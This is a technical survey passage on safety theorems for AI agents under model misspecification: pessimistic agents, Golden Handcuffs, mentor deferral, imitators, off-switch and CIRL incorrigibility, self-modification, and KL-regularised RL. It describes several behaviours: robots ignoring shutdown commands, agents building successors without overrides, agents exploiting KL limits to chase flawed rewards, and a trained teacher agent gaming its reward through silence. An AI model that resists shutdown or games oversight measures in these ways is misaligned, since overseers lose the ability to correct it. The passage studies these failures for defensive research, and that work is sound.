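Neural networks offer another way to approximate Solomonoff induction. Suppose a designer repeatedly draws a world ν from a prior w, generates a sequence from ν and trains a network to predict each symbol. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is exactly the mixture ξ. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training networks this way on the output of randomly chosen programs, gradually relaxing limits on program length and running time. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. Putnam's argument still applies, since a trained network is a computable predictor.

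A trained network only comes close to the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what remains of the mixture's guarantee if the network's total expected log loss exceeds the minimum by at most η bits. They prove that its total squared prediction error in a world of prior weight w is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is the usual logarithmic one, which comes from learning which world is true. The second comes from approximation and grows in proportion to 1/w. With η = 0.01, approximation raises the bound only from 5.5 to 5.8 for a world of weight 1/32, but from 22 to about 11,500 for a world of weight 2^−20 (about one in a million).

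Li and Teng prove that the second term can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose some history has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture but is certain in one particular world. A network that matches the mixture everywhere else could guess at random for 10,000 steps after that history. This would raise its expected training loss by at most 0.01 bits, but in that world all 10,000 predictions would be useless. For Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many computable worlds allow errors on this scale.

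The average case is much better, because if worlds occur with the probabilities the prior assigns them, approximation adds only an amount proportional to η to the expected error. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how a model can score well on benchmarks and still do badly in rare environments. A low average loss during training is therefore also weak evidence about performance in any particular rare world.

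They also consider the case where worlds occur in different proportions after training than during it. If no world becomes more than C times as likely as it was in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη. This gives designers a reason to generate extra training data for rare worlds that matter, because giving those worlds more weight in training lowers the C needed. But if a world that occurs after training had no weight in training, no finite C is large enough, so the bound guarantees nothing.

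## Which safety theorems need the truth to be in the class?

An agent that explores alone will eventually enter traps, so several designs let a Bayesian agent hand control to a mentor. The safety theorems for these designs usually come with the assumption that the environment class M contains the true environment μ, but not every proof uses that assumption. In at least one case, omitting μ from M makes the agent less useful, but the safety theorem still holds. Guarantees that depend on a model of a person are more sensitive to misspecification.

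### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. At each step, the agent selects environments from M in descending order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across this set.

Suppose β is 0.95 and the three leading environments have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.08. The first two weights sum to only 0.9, so the set includes all three. A familiar action is worth 0.6 in each of them, while a new action is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third. A Bayes-optimal agent would take the new action, but the pessimistic agent takes the familiar one. If β were 0.85, it would ignore the third environment and take the new action.

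Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so the mentor has to explore instead. The agent samples an environment from M and a policy from P, its class of mentor-models, and computes the policy's value in that environment. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter assume that M contains μ, that P contains the mentor's policy, and that true rewards always exceed some positive number. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

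Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action. M has to contain every environment that programs can generate within certain limits on time and memory, and recognizing E must fit within related limits. Let μ′ be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ′)

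the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that does so, or E never happens. The designers don't need to know how to define E.

The proof works because no observation can distinguish μ′ from μ until E happens. While μ′ remains in the agent's top set, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else, or defers if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

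### Where the proof uses the truth

Cohen and Hutter need the weight of μ′ to stay high enough to keep it in the top set. When μ generates the data, the probability that the weight of μ ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and the weight of μ′ stays proportional to that of μ. If M omits μ, the proof gives no lower bound on the weight of μ′, which M will usually omit too.

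Even when M contains μ, the theorem's condition on β can be hard to meet. If w(μ′) is 2^−120, β must be within about 10^−38 of 1 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, since the evidence from that period could greatly increase the weight of μ.

The safety proof does not use the assumption about the mentor, because the limit on how far μ's weight can fall holds whatever policy chooses the actions. If P is wrong, however, the performance results can fail. Suppose the agent's policy is worth 0.6 and the mentor's is worth 0.8, but every mentor-model that still has weight predicts a value of 0.5. The agent then has no reason to defer and never catches up with the mentor. Now suppose the agent's policy is worth 0.8 and the mentor-models wrongly predict 0.9. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers on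 5% of steps forever.

### Who takes the last step?

The theorem limits only which actions the agent takes itself, so the agent can still make E more likely. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will therefore eventually become 99% certain of the bias.

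Let E be the event that the observer reaches that certainty. E happens with probability 1, but if β is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't take the action that completes it, so the mentor almost certainly does. The agent's choices bring the record close to the threshold, and then a fair coin flip on one of the mentor's turns lands heads. If the mentor had made every choice, E would probably never have happened.

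A designer who relies on such a theorem must therefore trust the mentor to act safely in situations the agent has created, as well as those the mentor would have reached alone.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the environments in the agent's class can also give rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent maximizes ordinary expected value under its mixture ξ. Once it expects high rewards, it becomes cautious about trying anything new, because doing so could gain it little and might lose it a lot.

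Mentors take control in two situations:

- If the highest value the agent expects to achieve is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. This is the safety override.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This is how the agent explores.

With γ = 0.99, an exploration period that starts around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the average gap between periods is about 100 steps. Mentors therefore still choose about 70% of the actions. By step 10^12, their share has fallen to about 4%.

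Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls in value over the first T steps. With a single mentor, the main term for large T is

4 × (L + 2)² × T^(2/3) × ln(1/w(μ))

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. But with L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^−100 for μ, the bound stays above T, the largest possible total shortfall, until about step 2 × 10^25. If M omits μ, the logarithm is infinite and the bound is never informative.

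### A safety proof without the true environment

The safety theorem uses a measure of novelty called stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly then. A short program can halt when the agent first opens a certain valve, but halting at an ordinary moment usually takes a longer program. The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly then. If a 10-bit program halts then, this chance is at least 2^−10.

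The proof attaches a tripwire, a program that reads the history as it grows, to each environment. The environment behaves normally until the tripwire halts, and every reward after that is −L. AIXI's class contains all these combinations, and joining an environment to a tripwire takes only a fixed number of extra bits, k. Therefore, after any history, the probability under ξ that all later rewards are −L is at least 2^−k times the stopping probability at that moment.

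If the probability of ruin is p, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,000, a probability of about 0.2% is enough to lower this bound to −1 and activate the override. The same bound applies after each action the agent considers, so it won't choose an action that would make the next moment too novel.

Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the agent's own optimizing policy never causes an event E before a mentor does, provided that

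L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant that depends on the universal machine but not on E or L.

This proof doesn't refer to μ. Ebtekar and Cohen assume at the start that ξ includes μ, but they use the assumption only for the capability results. The safety argument compares the agent's hypotheses with one another after a given history, regardless of what produced that history. Even the true rewards don't have to be between 0 and 1. The conclusion holds for every possible history, whereas the pessimistic agent's guarantee can fail with some small probability.

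The proof needs the class to contain the tripwires, nearly all of which are false hypotheses. If a designer replaced AIXI's class with a smaller one that contained μ, the safety theorem could still fail, because the smaller class might have no environment in which E leads to ruin. The proof also needs the agent to calculate its expected value exactly, which no program can do for AIXI's mixture.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the earlier safety bound is looser because it depends on the complexity of the environment. That dependence looks avoidable. Suppose the pessimistic agent's prior also gives shorter programs more weight, and that adding "reward 0 forever after E" to any environment takes 20 bits. Until E happens, these modified environments together have at least 2^−20 of the current weight, whatever the history. If 1 − β is below 2^−20, or about one in a million, the top set must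 include at least one of them, which makes the worst-case value of causing E zero. Cohen and Hutter don't make this argument, but it uses their definition of the agent and doesn't involve μ.

### The price of coverage

Every extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that Golden Handcuffs needs. If K(E) + C is 20, L must be about one million, and if it is 100, L must be about 10^30. A test that takes 20 characters of code, at eight bits each, could require an L above 10^48 before we add C. Doubling L also roughly quadruples the main term in the capability bound, so the bound takes about 64 times as many steps to become informative.

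The complexity of the world can also come back in, because describing the event may require describing part of the world. "The agent has just opened valve 7" is short, but "the agent has just taken an action that will burst a pipe" requires a program that can predict when pipes burst. If no program can make that prediction, K(E) is infinite and no L is large enough. A designer could choose a simpler event, such as a sensor reporting a burst pipe, but then the theorem ensures only that a mentor takes over after the report.

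A larger L also extends the guarantee to repetitions of an event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the agent's optimizing policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. After mentors have caused E 36 times, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

The override does not distinguish between harmful and beneficial novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't reach achievements that are simple to describe but beyond all the mentors. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

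### What the agent loses when μ is missing

Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how often the safety override activates. For the agent to expect a value of −1 or lower, it must give future negative rewards a discounted probability of at least 1/L. True rewards are never negative, so all of this probability is misplaced, and dominance limits the total. The expected number of steps on which the override activates is therefore at most

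L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a weight of 2^−100, the bound is about 6.9 million steps. A human mentor making one decision a minute, day and night, would need about 13 years. If M omits μ, the bound is infinite, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that defers forever. So when the environment class is wrong, the first guarantee this agent loses is that it will be useful.

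The guarantee can weaken gradually. The same proof works if we replace ln(1/w(μ)) with the total KL divergence from μ to ξ, which is small if some member of M predicts well. But the factor L/(1 − γ) is 100,000 here, so the bound ensures that the override activates on at most 10% of steps in the long run only if the best member of M loses at most 10⁻⁶ nats per step. If it loses more than 10⁻⁵ nats per step, the bound is uninformative.

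The safety theorem requires few of the deferrals in this allowance. The stopping probabilities along a single history add up to less than 1, so with L = 1,000 the theorem can require at most 500 deferrals because of a moment's novelty, even over an infinite history. The remaining deferrals happen because the agent gives too much weight to ruin at moments that aren't especially novel. A designer who finds them too frequent might lower L, but the safety theorem would then cover fewer events.

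### When the true model has rivals

For some safety claims, M must also favor the right model over others that fit the data equally well. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose reward is a number that a human types in. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another, it is the human's satisfaction. The two models may give the same predictions until the agent has a chance to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would avoid seizing it if its top set included the satisfaction model, but Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument rather than a theorem.

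BoMAI (Boxed Myopic AI), which Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter proposed in 2020, relies on an explicit assumption about such rivals. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize reward only for the current episode, which ends if the operator leaves, so it should have no reason to influence the outside world. But it might believe a false model in which its rewards depend on outside events. The proof assumes that any accurate model of this kind needs more memory than some accurate model without the dependence. A prior that penalizes memory use strongly enough then favors the harmless model. The assumption concerns how much memory the false models need, so including μ in M doesn't establish it.

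### Imitating someone outside the class

A wrong policy class didn't affect the pessimistic agent's safety because that agent uses its model of the mentor only to decide when to defer, whereas an imitator uses its model of a person to choose its own actions.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that can ask a human demonstrator to act in its place. The imitator keeps a set of policies the demonstrator might be following. A policy belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all policies ranked at or above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if the set contains one policy that picks heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, and another that picks each 50% of the time,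 the imitator picks heads 50% of the time, picks tails 30% of the time and asks 20% of the time.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action on its own. The probability that the true policy always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. If α is a hundredth of w, that is at least 99%. The imitator also asks the demonstrator less and less often.

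Cohen and colleagues use these results to prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. The numerical bound is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, it is informative only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−7,000,000, so in practice it covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause. The researchers don't know whether a better rate is possible.

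All these theorems assume that the demonstrator's policy is in the class. Suppose instead that the demonstrator flips the fair coin from the earlier example, and the imitator considers only heads rates of 0.2 and 0.8. While both rates are in the set, the imitator queries the demonstrator 60% of the time. With α = 0.0001, one rate drops out once the counts of heads and tails differ by 7, which takes 49 queries on average. With only one policy left, there is no disagreement to trigger a query, so the imitator never queries again and chooses heads either 80% or 20% of the time forever.

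The imitator learns about the demonstrator only by querying, so its belief stops changing once it stops querying, whereas the agent that only watched this coin kept changing its belief. Reducing α to 10^−14 raises the average number of queries to 576 but doesn't change the outcome.

A class that leaves out a rare distinction can be more dangerous. Suppose a driver always stops if a child is near the road, which happens on 1% of trips, and otherwise keeps driving. If every policy in the class ignores children, the best-fitting one keeps driving with 99% probability, whether or not a child is near. An imitator that has settled on this policy will almost always drive past a child without asking the driver for help, even though the driver would always have stopped.

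Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They find it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. Part of the original argument still holds, because the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the approximation's while the approximation is in the set. But the proof that the true policy stays in the set doesn't cover an approximation. The conjecture also doesn't apply to the driver, because the best approximation itself drives past children.

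They illustrate their imitator with a simulated travel agency, where it learns to choose restaurant features for three demanding clients. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The class contained 531,441 policies, including the demonstrator's, so this success doesn't test the conjecture.

### Uncertainty as a reason to obey

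The designs above build deference into the agent's rules. Another approach gives the agent a reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot gives an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the value will allow the action only if it is good, so proposing it is worth 8 on average. In general, a robot facing such a human never loses by letting the human decide, and it strictly gains if it assigns positive probability to both the action being good and the action being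 bad.

If every reward function in the robot's class makes the action good, the robot gains nothing by asking the human first. It is indifferent between asking and acting if the human never makes mistakes, and prefers to act immediately if the human sometimes does. The theorem therefore depends on the class including some reward functions under which the action is harmful.

Misjudging the human can also remove the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot in the example believes that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Proposing the action is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot acts without asking if e is above 1/3. If the human actually errs only 1% of the time, the robot loses an average of nearly 3.9 by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider deference always desirable, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off.

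*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers the human's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The paper also examines how the robot's performance degrades if it has the wrong model of what the human cares about or of how rational the human is. For example, suppose someone keeps ordering a robot to take a slow route because it is quieter. If every hypothesis in the robot's class assumes the person only wants to arrive sooner, the robot has to treat each order as a mistake, however many times the person repeats it.

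### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot ignore a shutdown command. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is worth 1. The human knows θ. The robot gives each value a probability of ½ and can learn from the human's orders.

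One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. It prefers the risky action under either value of θ, so no order can change what it does. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 with probability 5%, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so the average payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 to the robot and continuing is worth more.

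The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but none of its hypotheses makes shutdown the best choice. Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume the robot has the correct beliefs about θ, which requires the right reward function. He argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on designers avoiding such errors.

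If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding may look for a way to avoid the state where the command works. Rewarding robots for shutting down makes the correctly programmed ones shut themselves down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise expect on reaching the state where the command works, a small accidental advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the button determines whether the robot avoids it or accepts shutdown.

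Milli and colleagues proposed a check for misspecification, which Carey calls policy-mixing. The robot obeys for an initial period and then tests whether its model predicted the human's orders. If not, it keeps obeying. The check can't reveal an error about a distinction that the robot's model doesn't make, as an example from Carey shows. Suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. It then stops following orders and always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and then never shuts down.

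Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the reward function, the prior or the set of actions is wrong. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module. Golden Handcuffs avoids part of this problem because its agent plans as if it will never yield to a mentor, so it expects no gain from preventing a mentor's override. But Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor without the override, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

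## How much approximation error can a safety claim absorb?

The safety proofs for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs assume that the agent computes its probabilities and values exactly, which no real agent can do. Some safety claims weaken in proportion to the error, but others can fail because of a tiny error in the wrong place.

### Corrigibility with a margin

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an assistant five separate rewards, in descending order of weight: for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. In the simplest version, the assistant chooses once whether to wait for approval, disable the switch and act, or shut itself down.

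The weights make waiting the best choice by at least some margin. Let α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ be the weights on waiting, truth, reversibility and the task, and let the task reward lie between −B and B. The margin is then

2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

The first term is what the assistant gains by waiting, and the rest is the most it could lose on the other rewards.

A real assistant would have to learn these rewards. Nayebi calls the largest difference between the learned and intended totals the model error, and the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one the control error. If the assistant takes an unsafe first action with probability p, then waiting instead would raise its expected reward by at least p times the margin. A nearly optimal assistant can't have much left to gain, so

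p × margin ≤ control error + 4 × model error

If both errors are 0.01 and the margin is 0.5, p is at most 0.1. Halving both errors halves the bound. Lying and irreversible actions each have their own margin. If all three margins are at least 0.5 and both errors are still 0.01, the chance of at least one of the three failures is at most 0.3.

The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Nayebi measures the control error against the intended reward, so the control error already includes any loss from the model error, and p times the margin can't exceed the control error alone. If we measure the control error against the learned reward instead, a factor of 2 is enough, and the bound in the example falls to 0.06.

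A designer can't make these bounds arbitrarily small by increasing the weights. Suppose the learned reward for waiting is off by up to 0.01. Giving it a weight of 10 widens the margin for waiting but also raises the possible error to 0.1. If the margin for telling the truth stays at 0.5, Nayebi's bound on the chance of lying is at least 0.8.

### What a uniform error bound demands

The model error in this theorem is the largest error over all possible histories, which include the messages the assistant sends. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but a small average doesn't ensure a small maximum. Suppose that for one message in a million, the learned reward for disabling the switch is +1, the same as for waiting, when it should be −1. The mean-squared error is then only 0.000004, but an assistant that searches for high rewards may find that message and send it every time.

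A test on 10,000 random histories would have only about a 1% chance of finding such a mistake. If the assistant can choose from 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible 20-token messages, so no test can cover them all. This theorem needs low error everywhere, whereas machine learning ordinarily provides low average error. Nayebi nonetheless regards what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization.

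The bound is much weaker over many rounds. An unsafe action now might increase every later reward, so the margin must exceed the most the assistant could gain later. If each round's total reward lies between −R and R, the margin is at most 2R, while the discounted later gain could reach 2R × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The margin can exceed that gain only if γ is below ½. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range, but clipping every reward to the same range also shrinks the margin.

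Even when γ is 0.4, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the error by about 6,400. The tenth round has so little weight at the start that an assistant could plan an unsafe action for it and still count as nearly optimal.

### Self-modification

Discounting causes the same problem for agents that can rewrite themselves. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can choose, at each step, both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

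In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies. If it judges the future by the goal it would have afterwards, the replacement looks perfect. If it uses its current goal instead, it expects that it would stop trying to win after the replacement, so it keeps the goal it has, and the designers don't have to penalize self-modification or limit which modifications it can make.

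This result assumes a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose initial policy comes within ε of the best possible value. They proved that its expected loss from step t onward can reach

ε / γ^(t−1)

until it hits the maximum possible loss. They also showed that this bound is nearly tight.

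Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent accepts a loss of 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 1. It could replace itself with a successor that acts perfectly for 917 steps and then as badly as possible forever. At the first step, everything after step 917 carries less than 0.01% of the weight, so the replacement is nearly optimal. If γ were 0.9, the successor would have to act perfectly for only 88 steps.

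The loss can also be immediate if it is unlikely enough. If a successor ruins everything only after a first percept that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, the average loss is at most 0.0001.

Errors in the agent's knowledge don't compound in this way. A perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor never adopts a successor that it expects to do worse. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.02 in normalized value, however often it modifies itself. For a wrong world model, the bound includes the horizon factor from the simulation lemma but doesn't grow with time.

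This contrast depends partly on the theorems' assumptions, which limit the error in the agent's utility function and world model after every possible history but limit the optimization error only at the start. Tětek and colleagues also show that wherever the current agent is still within ε of the best value, it does at most ε worse than the original policy would. But an agent that optimizes only approximately may not ensure that its distant successors stay within ε of the best value.

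These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way.

### Staying close to an approximate imitator

Developers often train a language model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to improve its behavior. To stop it from drifting too far, they penalize or limit the KL divergence from its new policy to the original model (the base policy). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail if the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person.

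Suppose the trusted person never presses a red button, but the imitator assigns a 1% probability to pressing it because it lacks the data to rule this out. The imitator is still good, since the KL divergence from the person's policy to the imitator's is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator. A limit of 5 nats on divergence from the imitator therefore allows the agent to press the button, even though its divergence from the person's policy is infinite.

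Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's mixture. For every program that might describe the person, the mixture also includes a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues high reward from that point on. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two. If specifying the change takes 30 extra bits, the variants together have at least 2^−30 of the weight. After the event, the agent can therefore pursue high reward for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats.

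The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. The agent can keep the number of extra bits low by waiting for a new event that is simple to describe.

More data about the person helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The largest limit on KL divergence that would keep the agent from near-maximal reward therefore also rises extremely slowly.

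Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, because the only actions that become more likely would be the ones that maximize the flawed reward, even if the base policy copies the trusted person exactly. Under a KL limit, an action that has probability zero under the base policy stays at zero, but this protection is weak because a Bayesian imitator rarely gives an action probability zero.

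### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. A separate program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence in each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats. A limit of 10 nats is only about 0.04 nats per token.

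With a limit of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agent used much of its limit on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent used few additional nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it used nearly all of them to move towards the same behavior, with moderate success.

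Lengthening the conversation didn't weaken the effect. With the limit on total divergence unchanged, the proportion of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The researchers therefore recommend that developers consider total divergence instead of the average per token.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

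The experiment doesn't show how much of this behavior came from errors in the base model. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can make any behavior certain if the base policy gives that behavior at least a 1 in 22,000 chance, so some odd behavior would be possible even with a perfect imitator. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, but they didn't measure this.

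The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test its claim that high-reward policies are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also excludes one of the four agents trained with 10 nats because that agent earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe what happens when optimization succeeds.

### Where the errors fall

The bound on a Bayesian forecaster's total loss doesn't determine where the errors occur. If the true world has a prior weight of 2^−100, the bound is 69 nats, which leaves room for about 15 events that the forecaster had given a 1% chance, or five that it had given a one-in-a-million chance. Over a million steps, these errors would hardly affect the average loss, but they could include the forecasts that mattered most, such as whether a plan would disable human oversight.

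In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some hypotheses in a universal prior might err in exactly these places. The prior includes short programs that simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes. If they realized that people elsewhere were relying on a universal prior, they could make part of their universe match those people's data until an important decision, then produce a false prediction to influence it.

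The misleading hypothesis is a program that must specify the laws of a simulated universe and where to read the output. The honest hypothesis must specify our laws of physics and then pick out our sensor data from everything else in the universe. If the honest hypothesis needs 20 more bits, the misleading one starts with about a million times as much weight.

One reply is that dominance still limits the damage, because a hypothesis loses most of its weight when it makes a confident prediction that turns out wrong. This is reassuring if the forecaster can recover from a few mistakes, but not if the first one is irreversible.

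Another reply is that the simulated beings also have to pick out our data. If they divided their efforts equally among a million possible targets, specifying each one would take an extra 20 bits. Christiano expected them to concentrate on data that would influence important decisions, which would reduce the number of extra bits.

A prior that penalizes long running times would penalize simulating a whole civilization, but it would also penalize an honest simulation of our universe. Nobody has worked out how long either program would be, so the argument shows that these selective errors are possible but not that they are likely.

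The result about imitators needs a much weaker premise. Because the agent itself seeks out the behavior that the misleading hypotheses predict, those hypotheses don't need to outweigh the honest ones or contain intelligent beings. If a misleading variant takes 20 more bits to specify than the honest hypothesis, it changes an ordinary forecast by only about one part in a million, but an agent with a KL limit could act on it using about 14 nats of that limit.

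### Errors on the safe side

Errors don't reduce safety if they always make the agent more cautious. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose using the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy instead. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the demonstrator's policy is in the imitator's set of plausible policies.

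The measured divergence can then only overstate how far the agent is from the demonstrator, so any agent within 5 nats of this imitator is also within 5 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never presses the red button, the imitator assigns probability 0 to pressing it, and the agent cannot press it under any finite limit on the divergence.

Like the imitator, the agent must sometimes ask for help or do nothing. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator, and any approximation would also have to avoid giving dangerous actions too much probability. If the approximation gave the red button a probability of 0.1%, pressing it would add only 6.9 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the approximation. Several trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong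 argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Research on safe robot exploration applies the same idea to models of the world. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent may take an action only if every state in the set is safe and leaves the agent with another permitted action. If the model is well-calibrated, the agent therefore stays safe forever, and errors can't accumulate.

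Suppose a robot is 100 cm from a ledge, and each move takes it forward by 45 cm. Its model puts the length of a move between 40 and 60 cm. After one move, the robot is 55 cm from the ledge, so the model rules out a second move, although it would have been safe. This error makes the robot less useful but not less safe. If the model's range were 30 to 40 cm instead, it would allow a move from 42 cm away, and the robot could walk off the ledge.

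Yang and colleagues describe a method that alternates between finding the largest set of permitted actions and using data from those actions to rule out possible next states. They prove that the permitted set only grows and the uncertainty only shrinks, until neither can improve further. A practical version explored several standard control tasks without breaking a safety constraint.

This guarantee still requires a form of realizability, because the initial sets must contain the true next state for every action. The agent also can't learn about states beyond the permitted set unless it assumes the environment varies smoothly. The proofs cover deterministic environments. In a random one, the sets would have to include every possible outcome, which might rule out every useful action.

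Errors in estimating the risk of ruin also have asymmetric effects in Golden Handcuffs. Overestimating the risk leads to extra deferrals, but underestimating it by 0.1 percentage points can raise an action's expected value by about 1 when L = 1,000.

### Bounding the probability of harm

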